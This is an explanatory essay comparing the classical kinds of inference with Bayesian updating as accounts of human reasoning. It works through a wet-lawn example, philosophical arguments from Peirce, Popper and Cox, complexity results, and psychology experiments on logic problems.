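# Do humans reason by deduction, induction and abduction, or by Bayesian updating? The evidence

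## Deduction, induction, abduction and Bayesian updating explained

Reasoning means drawing a conclusion from what a person already believes or has just observed. Philosophers traditionally sort it into deduction, induction and abduction. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. In induction, people use observed cases to infer something about unobserved cases, or a general rule, without certainty. In abduction, they infer a hypothesis that would explain an observation, as when a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. A separate tradition, which goes back to the eighteenth-century work of Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats belief as a matter of degree. It holds that people should revise their degrees of belief by a rule of probability theory whenever they get new evidence. This is called Bayesian updating.

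Psychologists first proposed Bayesian models of human thought in the 1950s, according to *Bayesian Models of Cognition* (Griffiths, 2024). People have asked ever since whether the mind reasons by deduction, induction and abduction or by Bayesian updating. The answer depends on what these four terms mean and on what would count as a person reasoning in one of these ways.

### The three classical kinds of inference

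Someone who believes that rain always wets the grass, and that it rained last night, can conclude by deduction that the grass is wet. If both beliefs are true, the conclusion must be true. Someone who finds wet grass after each of thirty rainy nights and concludes that rain always wets the grass is using induction. The thirty nights do not guarantee the conclusion, since the owner might cover the lawn tomorrow. Someone who sees wet grass and concludes that it rained is using abduction. That conclusion could easily be wrong, because a sprinkler would have left the lawn looking the same.

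The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who coined the word "abduction", noticed that all three arguments consist of the same three statements in different orders. In *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, an 1878 magazine article, he called these statements the rule, the case and the result. His example was a bag of white beans, but the lawn example works as well.

| Kind of inference | Premises | Conclusion |
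|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rain wets the grass (rule). It rained last night (case). | The grass is wet (result). |
| Induction | It rained on these nights (case). The grass was wet after them (result). | Rain wets the grass (rule). |
| Abduction | Rain wets the grass (rule). The grass is wet (result). | It rained last night (case). |

At that time Peirce called the inference in the bottom row "hypothesis" and thought it much weaker than induction. Induction extends what a person has seen to more of the same, whereas hypothesis goes from facts of one kind (wet grass) to a fact of another kind (rain that nobody saw).

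Deduction differs from induction in that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. *What Is Induction and Why Study It?*, by the psychologist Evan Heit, gives two counterexamples to the common textbook formula that deduction runs from the general to the specific and induction from the specific to the general. "Dogs have hearts, so wolves have hearts" goes from specific to specific and is uncertain. "Dogs have hearts, so at least some mammals have hearts" starts from something specific, yet it seems deductively valid, at least once one adds that dogs are mammals.

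The border between induction and abduction is harder to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (Douven, 2011) says that induction relies only on observed frequencies, while abduction relies at least partly on how well a hypothesis would explain the facts. Someone who wakes to a wet morning could conclude by induction that it probably rained last night, because it had rained before most of the wet mornings they can remember, or reach the same conclusion by abduction, because rain would explain the wetness better than anything else they can think of. Psychologists often use "induction" more loosely. Heit equates inductive reasoning with uncertain, probabilistic reasoning in general, which includes abduction.

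A valid deduction stays valid whatever premises are added, but new information can undermine the conclusion of an induction or abduction. For example, the conclusion that it rained loses its support if we add the premise that the sprinkler ran all night.

"Abduction" also covers two activities, thinking of hypotheses and choosing among them. In his later work, Peirce mostly meant the first, and Douven sets out his schema for it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. The first premise is a surprising observation, and the second is that the observation would be expected if a certain hypothesis were true. The conclusion is only that there are grounds for suspecting the hypothesis is right. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that nobody can arrive at a new idea this way, because the hypothesis already appears in the second premise. The schema also doesn't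 choose between hypotheses, since more than one can fit it, as rain and the sprinkler both do in the lawn example. Finnur Dellsén gives a scientific case in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*: a burning object goes out in a vacuum, which would be expected under both the oxygen theory and the old phlogiston theory (on which burning things release a substance into the air).

Philosophers today mostly use "abduction" to mean choosing between hypotheses. They call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting, or giving extra credence to, the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. But Rolf Pfister notes that abduction has no commonly accepted definition, and much of the disagreement about whether people "do abduction" comes from this.

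In his mature account, Peirce treated abduction, deduction and induction as stages of a single inquiry, not as competitors. We arrive at the idea that it rained by abduction, deduce that the street should be wet too, then look at the street and judge the idea by induction. He still insisted on the "absolute disparateness" of the three in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), while admitting that in one earlier paper he had been so absorbed in induction that he forgot what was distinctive about abduction.

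### Bayes' rule and the wet lawn

Bayesian updating needs numbers. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose that a person, before looking out of the window, has a credence of 0.2 that it rained in the night. This is the prior. Suppose also that the probability of wet grass is 0.9 if it rained, and 0.1 if it did not, since the sprinkler sometimes runs. These are likelihoods: the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then divides by the total probability of the evidence. The result is the posterior, the credence after the evidence:

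P(rain | wet) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The upright bar means "given". Counting mornings makes the calculation easier to follow. Of 100 mornings, 20 follow rainy nights, and 18 of those are wet. The other 80 follow dry nights, and 8 of those are wet. So 18 of the 26 wet mornings follow rain.

Hanti Lin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, describes updating as an operation on possibilities, which gives the same figure. Here there are four possibilities: rain and wet grass (0.18), rain and dry grass (0.02), no rain and wet grass (0.08), and no rain and dry grass (0.72). On seeing the wet lawn, the person sets both dry-grass possibilities to zero and multiplies the other two by a common factor so that they add up to 1. Rain with wet grass remains 2.25 times as credible as no rain with wet grass. Lin's norm is only that credences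 ought to change as if the person had followed this procedure, and other procedures can have the same effect.

The posterior depends heavily on the prior. In a desert, where the person starts with a credence of 0.01 in rain, the same wet lawn raises it only to about 0.08. In a wet climate, with a prior of 0.5, it rises to 0.9. Further evidence can also reverse the conclusion, much as new premises can undo an abduction. Suppose the person then sees that the street outside is dry, which has a probability of 0.05 if it rained and 0.95 if it did not. If lawn and street are independent once one knows whether it rained, the posterior of 0.69 becomes the new prior, and credence in rain falls to about 0.11.

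### Why it is not a plain choice

Deduction, induction and abduction are kinds of argument, with premises and a conclusion that one either accepts or does not. Bayesian updating is a rule for changing credences, which are numerical degrees of belief, and it has no step at which one accepts a conclusion. According to Lin, many Bayesians regard the question of acceptance as secondary, or would rather do without it. Hájek and Lin remark in *A Tale of Two Epistemologies?* that traditional and Bayesian epistemology (the theory of knowledge and justified belief) differ so much in their central concepts and main concerns that they often hardly seem to share a subject matter. Argument and Bayesian updating are different enough that they can easily coexist.

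In the lawn example, all four work together. The prior of 0.2 may well come from counting past rainy nights, which is induction. Somebody thought of rain and the sprinkler as possible explanations, which is abduction in Peirce's later sense. Working out what each would do to the grass takes some deduction, and Bayes' rule then combines the numbers. If nobody has thought of a burst pipe, that possibility is included in "no rain" and has no credence of its own.

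These accounts become rivals when they are meant to describe mental processes. Heit separates a "problem view", on which induction and deduction are types of problem that one can tell apart on paper, from a "process view", on which they are psychological processes. A person given a deduction problem may not use a deductive process to solve it. Some psychologists hold that people tackle logic puzzles with the same probabilistic reasoning they use for everything uncertain. Others hold that people build and inspect mental models, each representing a single possibility. These theories conflict, and definitions cannot settle which is right.

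People also debate this question outside universities. *Does Abductive Reasoning really exist?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes that inferring flu from fever, cough and weakness doesn't need a third kind of reasoning, because induction from past cases gives the probabilities and deduction picks out the highest. One commenter recognised only deduction and Bayesian reasoning, dismissing induction and abduction as "pre-Bayesian gropings in the dark". Another replied that Bayes' rule can confirm a hypothesis but does not generate one. The post's writer then conceded that they had been thinking of an "optimal Bayesian" who weighs every hypothesis at once, which is "far from the human experience". In much of the thread, some participants are describing an ideal reasoner and others are describing actual people, and both descriptions could be right.

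### Two levels and three claims

Cognitive scientists have a standard way to distinguish such things, using levels of analysis proposed by the vision researcher David Marr. The computational level describes what problem a mind solves and what the right answer is. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that Marr also wanted this level to explain why the problem needs solving, which means looking at the environment. The algorithmic level describes the steps the mind takes to get its answer. Marr's remaining level describes the hardware, which in a brain is neurons. As the entry on levels of analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, several algorithms can achieve the same function, so knowing what a system computes typically isn't enough to tell how it computes it.

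The lawn problem already has two algorithms, multiplying and rescaling. A third involves no arithmetic with probabilities. A person recalls a few wet mornings and reports what share of them followed rain. If memory is a fair sample, the answers will average 0.69, though a person who recalls three mornings can only say 0, one third, two thirds or 1. Griffiths, who builds Bayesian models, grants that it seems implausible that people explicitly compute Bayes' rule every time they face an inductive problem. In his view, if a model fits behaviour, any theory of the steps people take has to produce results that match it. Dellsén similarly describes abduction in science as a collection of strategies that approximate probabilistic reasoning. Someone who agrees can call a scientist's thinking abductive at the level of steps and roughly Bayesian at the level of results.

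"People reason by Bayesian updating" can mean that their answers match the ones Bayes' rule gives (matching), that their minds carry out the rule's steps (process), or that they ought to use the rule (norm). Claims that people reason by deduction, induction or abduction can have the same three meanings. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Matching is the easiest to test. Experimenters can give people the numbers for the lawn, or let them learn the numbers from experience, and compare their answers with 0.69. Answers near that figure are evidence for matching. The evidence is stronger if the answers also move to 0.08 and 0.9 when experimenters change the prior, because people responding out of fixed habit would not change their answers. If people who know that rain has a prior of 0.2 keep saying 0.9, that is evidence against matching, because they are reporting the likelihood and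 ignoring the prior. For deduction, the corresponding test is whether people accept valid arguments and reject invalid ones.

Experimenters often cannot observe a person's prior. An answer of 0.9 is wrong for someone with a prior of 0.2 but correct for someone with a prior of 0.5, so a modeller who chooses the prior after seeing the answers can make many answers look Bayesian. Griffiths acknowledges that critics have raised this problem. One remedy he describes is to take priors from the environment, for instance by measuring how everyday quantities are distributed, before comparing people's predictions with the model. A match obtained this way is much stronger evidence than a match with a prior fitted afterwards.

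Matching answers cannot establish the process claim, because multiplying, rescaling and recalling all give 0.69 on average. Evidence that only one procedure would produce can help, such as how long people take, which problems they get wrong, or how their answers scatter. For example, Griffiths reports that people tend to produce each response about as often as its posterior probability, which on the lawn would mean guessing "rain" about 69 per cent of the time. A person who had calculated the posterior and wanted to be right as often as possible would guess "rain" every time. Someone who recalled a single wet morning and guessed whatever had caused it would show the observed pattern. This is some evidence for recall, though other procedures might produce the same pattern. Mismatches are in one way more informative than matches. Anyone who applied Bayes' rule correctly to the stated numbers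 would get 0.69, so a steady answer of 0.9 rules out that process, unless the person was working from different numbers.

The norm claim mostly rests on argument, since what people do cannot by itself show what they ought to do. Lin sets out the best-known argument, the Dutch book. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain, which add up to more than 1. If credences fix what a bet is worth, this person will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if it rained and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it did not. Together the bets cost $105 and return $100, so the person loses $5 whether or not it rained. Philosophers have extended the argument to how credences change over time. One objection is that a person who hates gambling may be confident of rain and still rightly refuse the bet. Another is that losing money looks more like a practical failing than a failure to track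 the truth. Some Bayesians therefore argue from accuracy instead. If a person's credences break the rules of probability, some other set of credences would be more accurate whatever turned out to be true.

Observing how people reason can still help us decide which method to teach. Suppose that, over several years, people who used a rule of thumb judged last night's weather more accurately than people who tried to calculate posteriors and kept making mistakes. That would be a reason not to teach the calculation, but 0.69 would remain the right answer for anyone who starts from those numbers.

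## Theoretical arguments about how the methods relate

### Deduction from uncertain premises

Probability theory presupposes deductive logic, in the sense that nobody can apply its axioms without knowing which statements are logical truths and which contradict each other. One axiom gives every logical truth, such as "it rained or it did not", a probability of 1. Under another, if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) notes this dependence on logic, and also describes classical logic as the special case of probability theory in which every statement has a probability of either 0 or 1.

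If the premises of a valid argument are certain, so is the conclusion. If the premises are uncertain, the conclusion's uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of theirs, where a statement's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of each premise's probability of being false. Philosophers usually associate this limit with Ernest Adams, although Patrick Suppes proved it first, in 1966. An argument is probabilistically valid if it respects this limit whatever the probabilities are. In propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), the probabilistically valid arguments are exactly the deductively valid ones.

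Suppose a person has a credence of 0.9 in "if it rained, the grass is wet" and 0.9 in "it rained". The two uncertainties add up to 0.2, so Adams's bound requires a credence of at least 0.8 in wet grass. Evans, Thompson and Over (2015), in *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, give a narrower range, which applies if "if A then C" expresses the conditional probability of C given A. On that reading, rain with wet grass has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and rain with dry grass has 0.09. The remaining 0.1 belongs to nights without rain, and the premises leave open how often the grass is wet after those. If it never is, the probability of wet grass is 0.81. If it always is, the probability is 0.91. A credence of 0.95 would satisfy Adams's bound but would still be incoherent, because 0.09 has already gone to rain with dry grass. (In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, people respected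 limits of this kind more often than chance would predict.)

Swapping the second premise and the conclusion gives the pattern of Peirce's abduction, and the range is then very different. Someone who gives 0.9 to "if it rained, the grass is wet" and 0.9 to "the grass is wet" can coherently have any credence from 0 to 1 that it rained. To get a definite answer, the person also needs to know how often the grass is wet without rain. So credences in the premises are enough to limit credence in the conclusion of a valid deduction, but an abduction needs further numbers.

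Adams's bound also explains why arguments with many premises are risky. Adams and Levine mention the lottery paradox. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, a person should have a credence of 0.999 for each ticket that it will lose. Together, these 1,000 premises imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. The bound allows this because the premises' uncertainties add up to 1. But anyone who accepts every statement with a credence above 0.99 and then reasons deductively will end up with a contradiction.

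Probability theory doesn't determine which belief someone reasoning deductively should change, and it doesn't identify valid arguments. A person with a credence of 0.9 in each premise and only 0.5 in the conclusion that the grass is wet has to change something, but could either raise the last credence or lower one of the others. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, asks how a valid argument constrains someone who is unsure of the premises, and assumes from the start that this person recognises the argument as valid. A person who is 70 per cent confident of a complicated logical truth already violates the axioms of probability, but the axioms provide no procedure for discovering this, so someone still has to do the proof.

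### Induction by updating

In 1748 David Hume asked what reason we have to expect that bread, which has nourished us in the past, will nourish us tomorrow. We can suppose without contradiction that it won't, so deduction cannot show that it will. We could argue that nature has been regular so far and will therefore stay regular, but that argument is itself an inference from past to future, the kind we are trying to justify. Hume did not doubt that people make such inferences. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that Bayes had a probabilistic answer by about 1749, and notes that some historians think it was a direct response to Hume.

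When a hypothesis guarantees the evidence, as "rain always wets the grass" guarantees wet grass after each rainy night, the likelihood is 1, and Bayes' rule reduces to dividing the prior by the probability of the evidence. That probability is normally below 1, so the posterior is higher than the prior. Laplace calculated how confident a person should be about the next case. If the person initially treats every possible success rate as equally credible and then sees n successes in n trials, the probability of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After thirty rainy nights, all followed by wet grass, that is 31/32, or about 0.97.

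However, the same person gives a credence of zero to the general law. A rate of exactly 100 per cent is one point among infinitely many, so its prior is zero, and no evidence can raise it. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, believed that all universal laws have a prior of zero and used this to argue against probabilistic induction, according to *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020). A Bayesian can avoid the problem by giving the law some credence at the outset, though the rules of probability also permit a prior of zero. If "always" gets 0.1 and the other 0.9 is spread evenly over all the rates, thirty wet mornings raise "always" to 0.775.

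Priors also determine whether a person learns from experience. One commenter on LessWrong illustrated this with a jar of ten red and white beads. For someone who knows that the jar started with five of each colour, drawing a red bead lowers the probability that the next is red from 1/2 to 4/9. For a second person, who knows only that each bead was red with some fixed chance and considers every value of that chance equally likely, the probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. For a third, who knows that a fair coin decided the colour of each bead, it stays at 1/2. All three follow Bayes' rule, but only the second becomes more confident that the next bead will be red after drawing a red one.

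The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a related difficulty in the 1950s. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first implies that emeralds first observed after that date will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

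If two hypotheses both guarantee the evidence, Bayesian updating multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. Popper called this result "shattering". *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (Masrani, 2021) illustrates it with the hypotheses "all swans are white" and "all swans are violet except in Austria, where they are white". Seeing white swans in Austria raises the probability of both by the same factor. Masrani concludes that the probability calculus cannot discover general laws and, since people can, that human cognition does not work by it.

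The mathematics is right, but the conclusion about people does not follow. One white swan in Hungary would eliminate the violet hypothesis. Until someone finds it, a person who started with a low credence in violet swans keeps a low credence in them and still considers the white hypothesis more probable. The argument shows that evidence cannot favour one hypothesis over another when both agree about everything observed so far. Any preference between them must come from something else, which for a Bayesian is the prior. Masrani's conclusion would require people to discover laws without any such initial preference, and the proof does not address whether they do. Bayesian updating does, however, move Hume's problem to the prior. A prior that favours regular worlds makes induction work, but Hume would ask what justifies that prior.

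Bad priors also cause practical problems. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group (2021) discusses neural networks with a probability distribution over their connection strengths, usually starting from a bell-shaped prior. Experiments suggest that this prior is partly why such networks predict worse than versions that depart from Bayes' rule.

Updating cannot supply a missing hypothesis, such as the burst pipe, either. Someone who considers only rain and the sprinkler may become nearly certain of one of them when both are false. The Cambridge group also mentions theorems showing that, in some situations, updating still settles on the right value of an unknown quantity although the model is wrong, but these theorems don't explain how anyone comes to think of the pipe.

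### Why credences should obey the rules of probability

The Bayesian system leaves priors very open, but Dutch book arguments are meant to justify the rest of it. The one described earlier concerns credences at a single time. The philosopher David Lewis devised a version for updating, which we can apply to the lawn example.

Suppose someone has the original credences, 0.26 for wet grass and about 0.69 for rain given wet grass, but plans to raise their credence in rain to 0.9 on seeing wet grass. A bookmaker who knows this makes three trades.

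1. Before anyone looks outside, the bookmaker pays the person $69 for a promise of $100 if it rained. The deal is off, and the money goes back, if the grass is dry.
2. The bookmaker also sells the person, for $2.60, a bet that returns $10 if the grass is wet.
3. If the grass turns out to be wet, the bookmaker sells back the $100 promise for $90, which the person now considers fair.

If the grass is dry, the person loses $2.60. If it is wet, the person loses $21 on the promise and gains $7.40 on the small bet, a net loss of $13.60 whether or not it rained. A person who planned to move to 0.69 could not be exploited like this. The argument only works against someone with a fixed plan that the bookmaker knows in advance, and who is willing to bet at these prices. (Bas van Fraassen used the same device against people who give extra credence to hypotheses for explaining well.)

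In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox derived the rules of probability with an argument that involves no money. One participant in a LessWrong debate, *Bayesian Epistemology vs Popper*, summarises its assumptions as saying that real numbers represent degrees of plausibility, and that these numbers agree qualitatively with common sense and are consistent. Specifically, Cox assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B, and that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A. Consistency requires that "(A and B) and C" get the same number as "A and (B and C)". Given some technical conditions such as continuity, the combining rule must then be multiplication, after a suitable relabelling of the scale. The assumption about "not A" then gives the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Bayes'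 rule follows because "A and B" is the same statement as "B and A", so one can write its probability as a product in two ways.

A critical rationalist who uses the name curi started that debate with a post objecting to the version of this argument in a textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes asks readers to grant that a conclusion can have "a certain degree of validity" although it does not follow deductively, and curi does not grant this. Cox's theorem does depend on that premise. It shows that people who want to grade plausibility with single numbers, and who accept its other assumptions, have to use something equivalent to probability, but it gives no reason to grade plausibility at all.

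Even if Cox's or Lewis's argument succeeded completely, it would not show how people actually think. The betting argument allows for people with incoherent credences, since the bookmaker can profit only from them. Rescorla points out in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* that the Bayesian axioms and updating rule began as norms for how people should operate, and that cognitive scientists only later used the theory to describe the mind. Animals that make consistently bad bets leave fewer descendants, so evolution might connect the norms to actual reasoning. But at most it would favour good results in the situations our ancestors often met, and a rule of thumb might have achieved those too.

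### Popper's case against induction

Popper agreed with Hume that nothing justifies induction, and went further by denying that anyone does it: "There is neither psychological nor logical induction." In his alternative, critical rationalism, knowledge grows by guesses and criticism. People propose a theory, deduce what it forbids, and look for that. If they find it and accept the observation, they can deduce that the theory is false. If they don't find it, the theory survives for now, but surviving tests never makes it more probable.

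On this view, high probability is not even desirable. "It will rain somewhere this month" is more probable than "12 millimetres will fall here on Tuesday", but it is much less informative and much harder to refute. The physicist Deutsch, in *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science*, takes the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun. Its negation explains nothing, so if the aim of science is to maximise some quantity, and the theory has an amount q of it, the negation has none. If that quantity were probability, the negation would have 1 − q. I think a Bayesian can accept all of this.

 

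Someone can use credence to measure how likely a theory is to be true and still want theories that explain a lot.

Popper and Miller (1983) also tried to prove, in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. The numbers from the lawn example are enough to follow the proof. The hypothesis is that it rained, and the evidence is that the grass is wet.

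1. "It rained" is logically equivalent to two statements taken together: "it rained or the grass is wet", and "it rained or the grass is dry".
2. The wet-grass statement follows deductively from the evidence. Popper and Miller take the dry-grass statement to be everything in the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence.
3. Define support as posterior minus prior. The evidence raises "it rained" from 0.20 to 0.69, a support of +0.49.
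4. It raises "it rained or the grass is wet" from 0.28 to 1, a support of +0.72.
5. It lowers "it rained or the grass is dry" from 0.92 to 0.69, a support of −0.23.
6. The two parts add up to the whole: 0.72 − 0.23 = 0.49.

The fall in step 5 always equals the prior probability that the evidence would not occur, multiplied by the posterior probability that the hypothesis is false (here 0.74 × 0.31). The probability therefore falls whenever the evidence was not certain beforehand and does not make the hypothesis certain. Popper and Miller concluded that "all probabilistic support is purely deductive", and that whatever goes beyond deduction always loses support.

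Nobody disputes the arithmetic. The main reply concerns the word "deductive". Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, distinguishes support that is purely deductive from support for something that happens to follow deductively. Given the evidence, the probability of "it rained or the grass is wet" must rise to 1 as a matter of logic, but the size of the rise depends on the starting probability, which logic does not determine. Eells compares two cases with the same deductive relations. In both, the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence loses 0.2 in probability. In one case the other part gains 0.3, so the evidence supports the hypothesis overall. In the other it gains only 0.1, so the evidence counts against the hypothesis. The deductive relations therefore cannot account for the difference.

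Other critics reject the split itself. Before anyone looked, most of the 0.92 probability of "it rained or the grass is dry" came from mornings with no rain and dry grass. Seeing wet grass rules those mornings out, so the statement had to lose probability even though rain became more likely. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) argues more generally that if the support for two parts has to add up to the support for the whole, and the deductive part has to get more than the whole does, then the support for the other part must be negative by subtraction, whatever "support" means. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* reports another objection, that if the rise in step 4 counts as deductive support, evidence can deductively support a hypothesis that it contradicts. Wet grass would support "there was no rain and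 the grass is dry", because the probability of "either that or the grass is wet" rises from 0.98 to 1.

These replies seem to me decisive against the claim that Bayesian support is really deduction. Even someone who accepted the Popper–Miller conclusion would still update from 0.20 to 0.69 on seeing the lawn, and would decide whether to take an umbrella on the same grounds as before.

### The claim that people think as Popper described

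In the LessWrong debate, curi also argued that Popper describes how people really think. People often judge "A and B" more probable than A alone, which breaks the rules of probability. According to curi, they do this because they are looking for explanations. "Economic collapse because of nuclear war" sounds like a good explanation, while "economic collapse" alone sounds like something that happens for no reason.

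One answer was that "A and B" can never be more probable than A, so a method that endorses judging it more probable is worse. This is a point about how people should reason, so it doesn't refute curi's description of how they do. Another commenter gave an everyday example of induction, in which a cyclist is late because rain turned the path to mud, and so leaves early the next time it rains. According to curi, the cyclist guessed that this would happen again and found no criticism of the guess. Curi argued that nobody can do induction, because infinitely many conclusions fit any set of observations and induction includes no instructions for picking one. The commenters replied that there are also too many possible guesses to criticise them all, so people must favour some from the start. Whatever makes the cyclist think of mud before anything stranger works much like a prior.

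The larger weakness is that curi's account is hard to test. When people look for confirmation instead of criticism, or plan as if nothing will go wrong, curi blames a tradition going back to Aristotle that taught them to seek justification. If curi takes good criticism as evidence that people think as Popper said, and explains its absence by Aristotle's influence, then no observation counts against the theory, and Popper would have objected to that. To be testable, the theory would have to predict when people will criticise their guesses.

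### Limits on computation

Another line of argument concerns whether a brain could carry out these methods at all. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij consider the problem of finding the most probable explanation. Given some observations, a set of hypotheses and a network of probabilities connecting them, the task is to find the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses. With 30 hypotheses there are more than a billion combinations. The problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves all cases without the time required growing extremely fast as the cases get larger.

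Bayesian modellers often reply that the mind only approximates the answer. But finding a combination whose probability is close to the maximum, or above any fixed threshold between 0 and 1, is also NP-hard. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that computing posteriors, whether exactly or by sampling, is also intractable in general. So even if people recall a few examples instead of calculating, as has been suggested, for some problems no manageable number of samples will give a reliable answer. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, objects instead that treating the mind as an approximation to Bayesian rationality stretches the notion of approximation too far.

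The classical methods are no easier to compute than Bayesian updating. Every known method for deciding whether a conclusion follows from its premises in propositional logic takes exponentially growing time in the worst case. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine the validity of every argument containing "all" and "some". Finding the most probable explanation is a form of abduction, and in 1991 Tom Bylander and colleagues showed that choosing the best explanation is intractable in general, even in a model that does not require probabilities. Critical rationalists face the same difficulty because they have to deduce a theory's consequences to test it.

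So intractability doesn't favour any of these methods over the others, but it does rule out some strong versions of the process claim, such as the idea that people compute exact posteriors over everything they believe, or see every logical consequence of their beliefs. Rules of thumb are fast, but they must fail in some cases, because a fast rule that got every case right would be a fast solution to an NP-hard problem, and hardly any computer scientists believe one exists.

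All these results concern the hardest cases of a general problem, and everyday problems may be much easier. The lawn example, for instance, has only four possibilities. Finding the most probable explanation becomes tractable if the network of probabilities is close enough to a tree, with few loops among its connections. Kwisthout and colleagues, who want to improve Bayesian models rather than abolish them, recommend that modellers state such restrictions and prove that they make the computation tractable. Experimenters can then test whether people do well on problems that meet the restrictions and badly on those that don't.

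## Experiments on logic problems

Untrained adults do well on the simplest deductions. Told that Alicia got wet if it rained, and that it did rain, they conclude that Alicia got wet. Logicians call this pattern modus ponens. Cariani and Rips, in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, report that between 89 and 100 per cent of adults accept it when they have no prior beliefs about the sentences. Only 41 to 81 per cent accept modus tollens (Alicia stayed dry, so it did not rain), which is equally valid. Many people also accept two invalid patterns: affirming the consequent (Alicia got wet, so it rained), which has the form of Peirce's abduction, and denying the antecedent (it did not rain, so Alicia stayed dry).

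People's answers match logic on some problems but not others. For half a century, psychologists have argued about the reasons, mostly over four sets of experiments.

### The main findings

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason invented the selection task. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to pick the cards they would need to turn over to find out whether the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other" is true of these four. Only a card with an A and a number other than 2 would break the rule, so the right choice is the A and the 7. The 2 cannot break it, whatever is on the back. In the earliest experiments, 46 per cent of people chose the A and the 2, 33 per cent chose the A alone, and 4 per cent chose correctly.

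*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 experiments. The percentages below cover only people who made one of the four standard selections, so they overstate the share of all participants who answered correctly.

| Kind of rule | Experiments | A | A and 2 | A, 2 and 7 | A and 7 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, as above | 104 | 36 | 39 | 5 | 19 |
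| Everyday, e.g. about journeys | 44 | 23 | 37 | 11 | 29 |
| Rule of conduct | 80 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 64 |

A typical rule of conduct is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most people see that they should check the beer drinkers and the under-age customers, the equivalents of the A and the 7. People also improve with practice. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) summarises a longer version of the analysis, in which participants who got feedback on their choices switched from looking for examples of a rule to looking for counterexamples.

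Ruth Byrne showed in 1989 that an extra premise can stop people from accepting even modus ponens. Told that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has an essay to write, virtually all of Byrne's participants accepted that she will study late in the library. When Byrne added "if the library stays open, she will study late in the library", only 38 per cent accepted the conclusion, although in classical logic it still follows. In later studies that explicitly asked what follows, about half typically accepted it. A premise that gives an alternative cause has a different effect. If people are told that Alicia got wet if it rained, adding that she also got wet if she fell into the pond doesn't stop them from accepting modus ponens, but it makes them less willing to infer from her being wet that it rained.

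People's existing beliefs also affect how they judge arguments. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students short passages containing two premises and asked whether a conclusion followed if the passage was true. Suppose that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people find hard to believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which people know to be true. The table gives the percentage of students who said that each kind of conclusion followed.

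| Experiment | Participants | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises. They accepted unbelievable conclusions much more often when they followed. The instructions for the third experiment told students twice to say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed, but two thirds still accepted believable conclusions that did not follow. *Debiasing by instruction* reports an experiment in which belief bias persisted despite extra instructions about logical necessity, although an earlier study had found otherwise.

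The students' comments suggest that they reasoned in different ways. In the second experiment, 29 of the 48 students who explained themselves accepted the valid but unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of those 29 mentioned both premises, compared with one of the 19 who rejected it. People can invent reasons for an answer after giving it, but some of these students had to think aloud as they worked.

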